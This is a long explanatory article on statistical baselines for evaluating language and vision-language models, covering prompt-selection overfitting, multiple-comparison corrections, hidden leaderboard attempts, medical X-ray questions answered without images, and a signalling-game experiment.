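|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score above ordinary chance | 82% | 81% | 98% |
| Validation score above the maximum random baseline | 79% | 92% | 79% |

In 100 typical cases, about 88 prompts exceed the ordinary baseline, and 17 of those then fail on the test set. About 63 exceed the maximum baseline, and 5 of those fail, but about 15 of the rejected prompts would have passed. The maximum baseline therefore produces slightly more errors in total but far fewer false positives. The better choice depends on whether a tester would rather use a test set on a prompt that fails or discard a prompt that works.

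The stronger baseline ranks the results in the same order, because its p-value, 1 − (1 − p)^t, always rises with p. The two rules therefore differ only in their cutoffs. The stronger baseline's advantage also varies by task. When Yauney and Mimno measured how well each rule separated successes from failures within single tasks, the maximum baseline did better on five tasks and worse on six. The outcome being predicted is also noisy, since a useless prompt would still score above chance on nearly half of all fresh tests.

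### Prompts that give similar answers

The formula assumes that the 200 guessers are independent, but one model's scores on 200 prompts are not. The model has the same knowledge and tendencies whichever prompt is used, so many of its answers stay the same when the prompt changes. Yauney and Mimno acknowledge that this dependence makes a rigorous test harder to build.

Agreement between prompts can change the p-value a lot. Suppose the model that scored 61 out of 100 is guessing, but any two prompts lead it to the same answer on a certain share of the questions. At 50% agreement, the prompts behave like separate guessers and the p-value is 0.97. Using a normal approximation, it falls to about 0.33 at 80% agreement and about 0.10 at 95%. At 100%, the 200 prompts amount to one and the p-value is 0.018. The maximum random baseline is therefore too strict for similar prompts, although in this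 example the result would be significant at the 5% level only if agreement were above 95%.

Similarity of this kind may explain why popular test sets have lasted so long. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. By accounting for this similarity, they could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same images.

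The baseline can also be too lenient, for two reasons. One is that a model may favour a particular answer, like the model that always chose C. If 65 of the 100 correct answers are "no", a prompt that makes the model answer "no" every time scores 65% and beats the baseline of 63.6%. A search through 200 prompts is quite likely to find one like this.

The other reason is that the formula assumes the candidates were fixed in advance, but automatic optimisers write new prompts in response to earlier scores. In theory, this feedback makes overfitting much worse. Mania and colleagues note that the error in the best score can grow with the square root of the number of attempts, whereas for fixed candidates it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. They also cite replication studies that found far less overfitting than this on popular benchmarks.

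If the set of prompts is fixed and the tester has kept every prompt's answers, applying the permutation null to the best score accounts for both the similarity between prompts and their favourite answers. The program shuffles the answer key, rescores all 200 prompts against that same shuffled key, records the best score, and repeats. Shuffling the key doesn't change the prompts' answers, so each prompt keeps its favourites and any two prompts agree as often as before.

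### Fresh questions or a Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is a test set that played no part in choosing the prompt. If the winning prompt gets 61 of 100 new questions right, the p-value is 0.018 however many prompts it was chosen from, and there is no need to estimate how similar those prompts were. But those 100 questions can't then be used to choose the prompt, and a small validation set is a poor basis for choosing. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), an optimiser picked prompts using only 16 questions. Between six and nine candidates tied for the best score, and the optimiser kept the first. A test set also stops being independent of the choice once a tester sees a disappointing result and goes back for another prompt. Yauney and Mimno suggest leaving the test set alone until a prompt has beaten the maximum random baseline on the validation set.

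Splitting the same questions many times gets more information from them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for 11 open models on maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In each split, they used half the questions to weight the competing prompts, giving more weight to higher scores, and the other half to score the weighted mixture. The average over ten splits stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the reference value for the mixture, while the winning prompt's score on the full set was 1.0 to 3.1 points above it, depending on the subject and search method. Some of that gap arises because the reference value describes the mixture and not the single winner.

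A Bonferroni correction needs no extra questions. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1, or equivalently divides the cut-off by that number. With 200 prompts, the 5% cut-off becomes 0.00025. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) proves that this keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. This holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

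When p is small, 1 − (1 − p)^t is almost equal to t × p, so Bonferroni and the independence formula seldom disagree. For 68 correct answers out of 100, Bonferroni gives 0.041 and the independence formula gives 0.040. A tester who distrusts the independence assumption can therefore use Bonferroni and get almost the same result. However, Bonferroni is just as strict when prompts are similar, so it loses power that only a method using the actual answers can recover.

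### Many tasks, metrics and models

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher tries several alternatives of any kind, such as tasks, metrics, models or trading agents. If a guessing model takes 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a report mentioned only a test it passed, the result would look like evidence of a specific skill.

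Some researchers now correct for this. Many use Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of K p-values with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection as the standard Bonferroni correction and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants anticipate what users need, reports 36 correlations between benchmark scores, based on only 16 models. One of its measures correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks before correction and with none afterwards. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which examines when models point out errors, 28 of 48 comparisons remained significant after correction, and the main finding still held.

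The count has to include comparisons that nobody reports. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, gives an example with nine ranked models. Only the eight gaps between adjacent models are of interest, but the library tests all 36 pairs and corrects for all of them. After the correction, three of the eight gaps are no longer significant.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) comes closest to the original idea of comparing the best with the best. It studies prompts meant to help a model on the group of examples where it does worst. The null hypothesis is that no prompt improves on the starting prompt, so the baseline has all the model's ability and lacks only the supposed improvement. Each bootstrap sample used the same questions for every prompt, so similar prompts still had similar results. Marchenko and Somov subtracted each prompt's observed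 gain to leave only noise, then built the null distribution from the largest remaining gain in each sample.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Best observed gain (points) | Average best gain by chance (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |

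Only the MultiNLI gain is larger than chance would explain. In the multilingual test, however, one prompt raised the model's accuracy in Amharic, initially its worst language, by a significant 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

Surveys of older papers suggest that corrections are still far from standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers, all from a 2023 conference, that gave models solved examples in the prompt. Three said they reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of the three said how many times it had used the validation set. The corrections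 in the 2026 papers mostly apply to differences between models or prompts, and seldom to the comparison with guessing that Yauney and Mimno designed their baseline for.

A related issue arises when a model gets many attempts at the same question. It will solve more problems with 100 attempts at each, but so will a guesser. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues used a guesser that listed the most common answers in the training set. On maths and factual questions, this guesser did better than repeated sampling from some of the models.

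### Attempts that nobody reports

Every correction so far requires the number of attempts, which outsiders often don't have. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that the site allowed some companies to publish only their best result. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so a gap of this size is ordinary noise, and a company that could choose would simply publish the higher score. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.)

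Open competition between many models has a similar effect, even when nobody hides results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. They estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high because it was the highest of so many. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

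A reader who doesn't know how many attempts were made can still calculate how many it would take for a result to stop being significant. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) does this for one model's lead over another. The answer depends on how similar the hidden variants are. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. On one leaderboard, 391 of the 394 leads checked were too small to be significant even for a single attempt, so the number of hidden attempts didn't matter for them.

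If a score has a p-value of p against random guessing, it remains significant at the 5% level as the best of t independent attempts when 1 − (1 − p)^t is at most 0.05. On 100 two-way questions, a score of 61 remains significant for up to two attempts, 65 for up to 29 and 68 for up to 250. A reader who suspects that a research team tried 50 prompts can therefore dismiss a reported 65 but take a 68 seriously, provided that the questions are independent and the answer key is balanced.

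## Medical image questions answered without the image

When the answer key is unbalanced, a model can score well by favouring one answer, even if it ignores the material it is supposed to judge. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, measured how far this happens with chest X-rays. Vision-language models take both images and text, and people often treat a high score on X-ray questions as evidence that a model can read X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues swapped, covered or removed the X-rays while keeping the questions fixed, and checked whether the answers changed.

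### The systems and the questions

Five of the eight systems were vision-language models: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B and two medical models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two more were language models used as controls, which received the question but no image. The eighth, RAD-DINO, used only the image, with a simple classifier for each medical finding. All eight have openly available weights, so the results don't directly measure how the leading commercial models perform.

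The 2,548 yes-or-no questions came from three sources.

| Source | What the question asks | Questions | Correct answer is Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CXR | Is a named finding present? | 452 | 452 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Is a named finding present? | 1,400 | 650 |
| ReXErr | Does a sentence from a report describe this X-ray? | 696 | 120 |

The MIMIC-CXR questions cover 13 findings, each with 50 X-rays that have the finding and 50 that don't. The remaining 100 questions are about "any acute abnormality" in a normal X-ray, so the correct answer is always No.

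The better text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% overall, below Gemma-4-26B (68.8%) but above LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), both of which were given the X-rays. The control's score excludes 251 report sentences for which it requested the image instead of answering. If those count as wrong, its score drops to 49.8%, below the 52.0% that a program would score by always answering No.

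The control did best on the MS-CXR questions, scoring 91.8%, which is 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma-4-26B on the questions that both answered. Every finding in the MS-CXR questions is present, so always answering Yes scores 100%. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, the control scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% from always answering No.

### A guesser with the model's habits

The two sources of questions about findings contain 1,852 in total, and the control answered 1,065 of them (57.5%) correctly. Coin-flipping would get 926 right on average, with a standard deviation of 21.5. The control's z-score is therefore 6.5, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 20 billion under the normal approximation. This firmly rules out coin-flipping, even though the control had no access to what the X-rays showed.

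The explanation is that the control said Yes to 92.6% of the questions, and Yes is the correct answer to 59.5% of them. A fairer comparison is with a matched null, a random answerer who says Yes equally often. As with the permutation null, its expected score is Σ p_i × q_i, where p_i and q_i are the shares of answer i in the model's answers and in the answer key:

0.926 × 0.595 + 0.074 × 0.405 = 0.551 + 0.030 = 0.581.

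The matched guesser would average 1,076 correct answers (58.1%), 11 more than the control got. Shuffling the control's own answers among the questions gives a standard deviation of about 11 correct answers. Against this baseline, the control's z-score is −1.0 instead of 6.5, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.86.

The control's scores also suggest that it answered No to every question about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and Yes to every other question. It answered No 137 times, which is exactly the number of pneumothorax questions, and this pattern of answers would produce its published scores on both sources.

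The coin-flip test is just as misleading for a model that mostly answers No. Mistral-Small-4-119B said Yes to only 8.4% of the questions and got 800 right, for a z-score of −5.9. A random answerer that said Yes equally often would also score about 42%, so the low score doesn't show that the model recognises findings and then denies them.

| System | Correct out of 1,852 | Score | z against a coin flip | Expected score for a matched guesser | Balanced accuracy |
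|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always No | 750 | 40.5% | −8.2 | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 800 | 43.2% | −5.9 | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 1,065 | 57.5% | 6.5 | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Always Yes | 1,102 | 59.5% | 8.2 | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1,150 | 62.1% | 10.4 | about 50% | 62.3% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 1,337 | 72.2% | 19.1 | about 54% | 68.5% |

The last column shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of questions with the answer Yes that a system gets right, and specificity is the same share for questions with the answer No. If a guesser says Yes with probability y whatever the X-ray shows, its expected sensitivity is y and its expected specificity is 1 − y. These always average to one half, so favoring either answer doesn't raise the expected score. The control's sensitivity is 92.1% and its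 specificity is 6.7%, which average to 49.4%.

Another way to correct for answer habits is to use the matched guesser's score as the chance level in the chance-corrected formula. The result is called Cohen's kappa, and it is −0.01 for the control. Kappa also measures agreement between people. In the same study, two radiologists gave the same answer on 81% of 200 X-rays. Their kappa was lower, at 0.62, because two people answering at random with the radiologists' answer habits would have agreed on about half of the X-rays.

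Constant answers can succeed even on benchmarks without an answer key. In 2024, researchers achieved high win rates by giving the same response to every prompt on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. Others have since trained judges that are more resistant to this tactic.

### What a guesser can learn from the question

The 50% chance level for balanced accuracy assumes a guesser that ignores the question. A text-only model can do better if some findings are present more often than others. The MS-CXR questions cover only eight of the 13 findings, and in those questions the finding is always present. A program that ignored the X-rays and answered Yes for those eight findings and No for the other five would get 852 of the 1,102 present findings right and 350 of the 750 absent ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 62.0%, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-32B's 62.3%.

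The control receives the same prompt whether a finding is present or absent, so its balanced accuracy within one finding is at chance by construction. Lotfinia and colleagues say this of these questions as a whole, but it doesn't hold when findings with different frequencies are combined. The systems in the study probably had no information about the mix of findings in the test, but a model tuned on similar questions could learn it.

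One remedy is to compare X-rays only within a finding. Lotfinia and colleagues took every pair of MIMIC-CXR questions about the same finding, one with the finding present and one with it absent. For each system, they counted how often the question with the finding present got the higher probability of Yes, with ties counting as half. The control scored exactly 50%, and the systems that used the image scored 66% to 76%. Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 57%, so its probabilities may contain a little information about the X-rays that hardly affects its answers.

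Lotfinia and colleagues also compared the systems on the 1,976 questions that depend on the image, which excludes MS-CXR and the sentences with only spelling errors. On these questions, the control's balanced accuracy was 53.0%, and Gemma-4-26B scored 10.4 points higher. The control's 3 points above 50% came entirely from the report sentences. It correctly rejected a third of the incorrect sentences it answered, presumably because some of them sound odd even without the X-ray.

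### Swapping the X-ray

A more direct test is to show the model a different X-ray and ask the same question. Lotfinia and colleagues did this twice for each of the 1,852 questions, using X-rays from other patients for whom the correct answer was either the same (the same-label swap) or the opposite (the opposite-label swap). They looked at the questions that a model had originally answered correctly. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep all those answers after the same-label swap and change all of them after the opposite-label swap.

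| System | Answers kept, same-label swap | Answers changed, opposite-label swap | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B and both text-only controls | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The swap score is the percentage of answers that changed after the opposite-label swap minus the percentage that changed after the same-label swap. For MedGemma-1.5-4B it is 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6. The same-label swap is the baseline because it measures how often answers change merely because the picture is different. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its answers after the opposite-label swap and 13.6% after the same-label swap, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

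The swap score is also a chance-corrected score. An answer is correct for the new X-ray if it stays the same after the same-label swap or changes after the opposite-label swap. MedGemma-1.5-4B was therefore right on 76.1% of one set of new X-rays and 53.5% of the other, an average of 64.8%. Each question has one new X-ray with the finding and one without, so any system that doesn't use the image averages exactly 50%, even if it is given the frequency of every finding. Correcting 64.8% for a chance level of 50% gives the swap score of 0.296. The swap test is stricter than balanced accuracy because the program that reached 62.0% without any images would get a swap score of zero.

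The four systems at the top of the table all use the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the finding changed. It would be wrong to conclude that half of those answers had nothing to do with the X-ray. RAD-DINO has no text to fall back on, and it still kept 40% of its answers, so ordinary mistakes in reading the new X-ray must account for part of the effect. (RAD-DINO's classifiers had trained on most of the replacement X-rays, so its true error rate is probably higher.)

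A positive swap score also doesn't prove that a model recognises the finding itself. The new X-rays differ in other ways, such as other diseases, medical devices or the angle of the picture, and some of these differences tend to occur with the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the analysis on 680 questions where all three X-rays had the same view. The four systems scored lower, at 16 to 34, but still well above zero. All eight systems also fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from a different hospital.

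Removing the image is less informative. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that normally use the image answered No whenever they gave an answer. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, and its output stated 1,562 times that the cat photograph contained no chest. A model that always answers No scores 0% if every finding is present and 100% if none is. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the model's default answer and the answer key, so a large drop doesn't measure how well the model reads X-rays.

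Tests that cover part of an image also need a baseline. A radiologist had marked where each MS-CXR finding was visible, and Lotfinia and colleagues put a black rectangle over that area. Gemma-4-26B changed 29.8% of its correct answers. It changed about 10% when a rectangle of the same size was placed elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position, so the black shape alone explains part of the effect. Two radiologists who saw rectangles over the marked areas changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that evidence was still visible outside the rectangle, rather than that the reader ignored it.

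The same radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On another set of 80, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, the text-only control scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med-7B, which always says Yes, scored 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues had picked those 80 partly because they were hard for models, but the difficulty couldn't lower LLaVA-Med-7B's score because Yes was the correct answer for all of them.

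### Choosing an answer without the question

Text-only controls belong to an older family of tests that withhold part of a task's input. In 2018, several groups of researchers trained models on partial inputs and found that they did surprisingly well. Some models judged whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only the second sentence, and others answered questions about a passage without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied the idea to language models without training them. They gave four models a few solved examples and the options from multiple-choice questions, but left out the questions.

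The models did significantly better than a majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The biggest gap was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue. The model scored 58.5% without seeing the situations. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the correct answers.

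Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the benchmarks. They showed each model the question with the correct answer as all four options, with blank options, or with no options, and asked for the right letter. Only a model that had seen the item before could know the letter, and almost no result beat the majority baseline. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, although the test would not detect a model that had learned the items with the options in a different order.

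The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. Balepur and colleagues showed the options one at a time and asked the model to label each one true or false. To compare the results with a four-way choice, they gave the model

- 0.25 if it labelled no option true, since it would have to guess
- 0 if it labelled some options true but not the correct one
- 1/n if it labelled n options true, including the correct one.

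On two of the three benchmarks, these scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together. When they saw all four, the models were apparently comparing the options with one another, as a student might pick the only even number in a list of odd ones.

The third explanation was that a model can work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the question from the options and then answer it, and this often worked about as well as choosing an option directly. In 43 cases they checked from a science test, LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and then chosen correctly, and in 42% of these its question meant the same as the original. A high score without the question can therefore come from knowledge and reasoning as well as from clues left by careless writing. Either way, the test can be passed without the input it was meant to require, a problem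 that also affects tests of hazardous knowledge.

### Whether models ignore the question when they have it

A model that can guess the answer from the options may still use the question when it is given one, as people usually do. Subtracting its choices-only score from its normal score therefore doesn't show how much it knows. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, looked for evidence that models ignore the question.

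Balepur and Rudinger built a contrast set of paired items, designed so that ignoring the question doesn't help. The two items in a pair have the same two options but different questions and different correct answers. One might ask about something the sun causes and the other about something the rain causes. A model that picks "the sun" both times gets one right and one wrong, so it scores 50%. To find the items, they searched six existing commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions where each one's correct answer was a wrong option for the other. This produced 820 items.

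Models that owe their high rank to choices-only shortcuts should rank lower on the contrast set. Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 models, and the ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so about four pairs changed order with five examples and about three with ten.

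This is good evidence that Balepur and Rudinger were right about rankings. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because shortcuts that helped every model by a similar amount would inflate all the scores without changing their order.

The MIMIC-CXR questions use the same principle as the contrast set, and image-free scores on them can fall to chance. For each of the 13 findings, half the X-rays have the finding and half don't, so a text-only model that always gives the same answer about a finding gets exactly half right. The control got 650 of those 1,300 questions right. Its overall score was below 50% because it got all 100 questions about normal X-rays wrong. On CheXpert, which has nearly the same design, its balanced accuracy was 49.6%.

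### Six medical benchmarks with parts missing

Newer models are still good at answering image questions without the image. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,706 multiple-choice questions with images from six medical benchmarks. They tested open models in 13 configurations, with different parts of the input missing. They then built a set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, from which they tried to remove the shortcuts.

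| What the model saw | Average score, all 7,706 questions | Average score, 1,000 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

Random guessing would score 22.1% on the full collection. Corrected for chance, the models scored 0.52 with the image and 0.41 without it, so they kept nearly four fifths of their advantage over guessing. GPT-5.4, the larger commercial model, scored 73.3% with the image and about 62% without it. Medical questions often describe the patient's history and symptoms, and a well-informed doctor could answer many of them from the description alone. Answering this way is legitimate, but it makes a total score of 62.6% a poor measure of how well the models read images.

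The modest options-only scores understate how much the options reveal, because prompting a model doesn't extract every clue in them. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model to pick answers from the options and the name of the source. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 38.1% overall and 57.8% on the MedThinkVQA benchmark, where random guessing gets 20%. The correct option is longer than all the others in 38.5% of that benchmark's questions, so always picking the longest would do nearly twice as well as chance.

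To test whether the length of an option influences models' choices, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options in 306 questions without changing their meaning. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, so the edits did not merely make the questions harder in general. Medical experts reviewed 150 of these and similar edits and judged 142 fully valid.

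On the 1,000 selected questions, the score without the image fell to 5.2%, which is well below chance. Random guessing would score between 20% and 26% on the benchmarks that supplied the questions, and even against 20%, a score of 5.2% on 1,000 questions is nearly 12 standard deviations too low. The selection probably caused this. Wang and colleagues kept 22.6% of the candidates, partly by scoring their difficulty and dependence on the image. If this favours questions that models get wrong without the image, similar models will get most of them wrong again. It would not lower a random guesser's expected score, because each new guess is independent of earlier ones.

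Selecting questions this way also collects faulty ones, which models get wrong for reasons unrelated to images. Experts classified 70 errors on the selected set and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the question or the data. Models scored slightly higher when Wang and colleagues removed the question text and left the image and options. The drop from 54.0% to 5.2% therefore overstates how much better the new set isolates image reading, although models clearly do better on it when they can see the image.

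### Shuffling the image-free scores

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked for individual questions that don't need their image. They used MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions whose makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three small vision-language models with and without the images, and averaged their accuracy on each question. The average was the same either way on 303 questions (20.2%).

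Many of these ties are coincidences, so they don't show that a fifth of the benchmark doesn't need images. Suppose a single model gets 60% of questions right with images and 25% without, and the two results are independent. It will be right both times on 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% of the questions and wrong both times on 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%, so the image will appear to make no difference on 45%. This is the same sum of products as for the guesser with matched habits, applied to right and wrong instead of Yes and No.

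Degtiarev and colleagues estimated the number of coincidences with a permutation null, shuffling the image-free results among the questions. They moved all three models' results together so that the models still agreed with one another as often as before. On average, 17.0% of the questions tied after shuffling. None of the 999 shuffles reached the observed 20.2%, so the p-value is 1/1,000, the smallest possible with that many shuffles. The excess over coincidence is 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions.

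The excess was also more stable than the raw percentage. Leaving out one model at a time raised the share of ties to as much as 34.4%, but the excess stayed between 3.2 and 7.7 points. It was largest in mathematics (6.6 points) and in science and technology (7.5 points), where background knowledge could replace the image. Questions about the general content of an image had no excess. On MMStar's perception questions, accuracy without images fell towards the level that a preference for certain answer options would produce.

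The excess doesn't measure how many questions can be answered from the text. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without it on only 26. Shuffling breaks every link between the two sets of results, including the link that arises because some questions are hard in any form, so a benchmark with many very hard questions would show an excess even if every question needed its image. Refusals also add to the ties. One of the models, gpt-5-nano, gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when the image was missing.

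Degtiarev and colleagues also tried their method on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes-or-no questions whose makers recorded which ones need the image. The excess was 5.4 points, again with a p-value of 0.001. But ranking the questions by how much the image improved accuracy was no better than chance at identifying the ones that need it.

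## A signalling game where consistent answers were no better than random

Swapping an X-ray shows whether a model's answers depend on the picture. A model can pass such a test and still be bad at the task if it reacts to something in the input that is unrelated to the right answer. In September 2026, a single researcher published an experiment that separately measures whether a model's answers depend on the input and how good they are. It uses a communication game, adapted from the board game *Deception: Murder in Hong Kong*, in which a formula gives the value of every possible answer.

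### One item of the game

Each item has two lists of ten objects. The secret pair consists of one object from each list, so there are 100 possible pairs. The player knows the pair and must help a partner, who otherwise sees only the lists, work it out by sending one description from a fixed menu. The main menu offers six sizes: a grain of sand, a chicken egg, a football, a washing machine, a taxi and an aircraft carrier.

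The researcher scores how well each option fits each object. The score is 1 if the object's size lies within the option's range and falls off exponentially outside it. An option's fit to a pair is the lower of its scores for the two objects. In one item, the pair is a grapefruit and a faucet. "About the size of a football" has a fit of 1.00, the best on the menu, and "about the size of a chicken egg" has a fit of 0.58.

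However, football-sized objects are common. Of the 1,118 objects in the study's pool, 468 belong to the football range and 231 to the egg range, so hearing "football" rules out fewer pairs. If all 100 pairs are equally likely at the start, a partner who takes the description literally should give the true pair a probability of

P(true pair | option) = (fit to the true pair) / (sum of the fits to all 100 pairs).

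The egg beats the football on this measure if its fits to the 100 pairs add up to less than 58% of the football's total. This item meets that condition, and the egg is the most informative option on the menu, although it describes the pair less well than the football does.

A random player sends each of the six options with equal probability, so the expected score is the average of their scores. With only six options and 100 pairs, a program can calculate the best-fitting option, the most informative option and the expected random score without simulation. These results are exact for the given size data and fit formula, but the formula is a modelling choice.

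The main analysis uses 125 size items in which the best-fitting and most informative options differ. On both measures, the best option in each item scores 1. Always sending the best-fitting option averages 0.691 on informativeness, while choosing at random averages 0.459.

Random choice scores well above zero because most options earn partial credit. A random player sends the most informative option one time in six and the best-fitting option equally often, and the other four earn about 0.27 on average. A model that scored 0.46 did no better than random choice, although against a baseline of zero it would seem to have nearly half the ability the game requires.

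### Two tests with different null hypotheses

The researcher tested seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. OLMo-2-7B and four sizes of Qwen3 had been trained to follow instructions. The other two were base versions of Qwen3 without that training.

The researcher scored each option by the log-probabilities the model assigned to its tokens (words or parts of words) and took the highest-scoring option as the model's choice, instead of having the model write an answer. The researcher used three scoring rules. The first adds up the log-probabilities, which favours short options, and the second averages them, which favours predictable ones. The third subtracts the log-probability that the option has when the menu appears without any objects. The researcher chose the third as the main rule in advance but reported all three, which makes 21 combinations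 of model and rule.

The first test checks whether a model's choice depends on the objects. Each model saw every item twice, with the options in a different order. Under the null hypothesis, the model ignores the objects and has fixed preferences among the options. If it picks option i with probability p_i, it repeats its choice with probability Σ p_i². A model that picks one option 93% of the time would therefore repeat itself on about 87% of items without using the objects. The researcher subtracted this expected rate from the observed rate and called the difference the excess.

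The second test checks whether the choices are more informative than random ones. Random choices score higher on some items than on others, with a standard deviation of 0.062 across items, so the researcher compared the model's score on each item with the random score for that same item. The researcher then bootstrapped the 125 differences, with 4,000 samples, to get a 95% interval for their average. If the interval includes zero, the test does not distinguish the model from a random player.

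The program resampled items rather than their 250 presentations because two orderings of the same item, like repeated runs, are not independent. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, has comparisons in groups of six that share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups widened its intervals by 11% to 27%.

### Responsive models with random scores

| Model | Excess (range over three rules) | Informativeness (range over three rules) | Rules under which it was not distinguishable from random |
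|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.048–0.130 | 0.498–0.555 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.059–0.094 | 0.543–0.577 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.090–0.223 | 0.561–0.609 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.143–0.260 | 0.654–0.670 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.048–0.146 | 0.472–0.601 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base | 0.024–0.133 | 0.463–0.505 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 0.154–0.216 | 0.481–0.503 | 3 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.459 | – |

All 21 combinations had a positive excess. The smallest values could be noise, since a repeat rate measured on 125 items has a standard error of up to 0.045. But seven models that ignored the objects would all have a positive excess only about once in 128 tries, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

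Eight of the same 21 combinations were not distinguishable from random choice on informativeness. With a Bonferroni correction for 21 tests, the number rises to 11. The clearest case is the base version of Qwen3-8B, scored by adding log-probabilities. Its excess of 0.216 was among the highest in the study, but its informativeness was only 0.022 above random.

This result doesn't show that the model was choosing at random. The intervals extend about 0.06 to each side, so the true advantage could be as large as 0.08, about a third of the distance from random choice to always sending the best-fitting option. A mean at the random level can also come from a mixture of very good and very bad choices. Means and medians differed noticeably in this study. Qwen3-8B's medians were between 0.74 and 0.86, well above its means, so it did better on a typical item than its means suggest.

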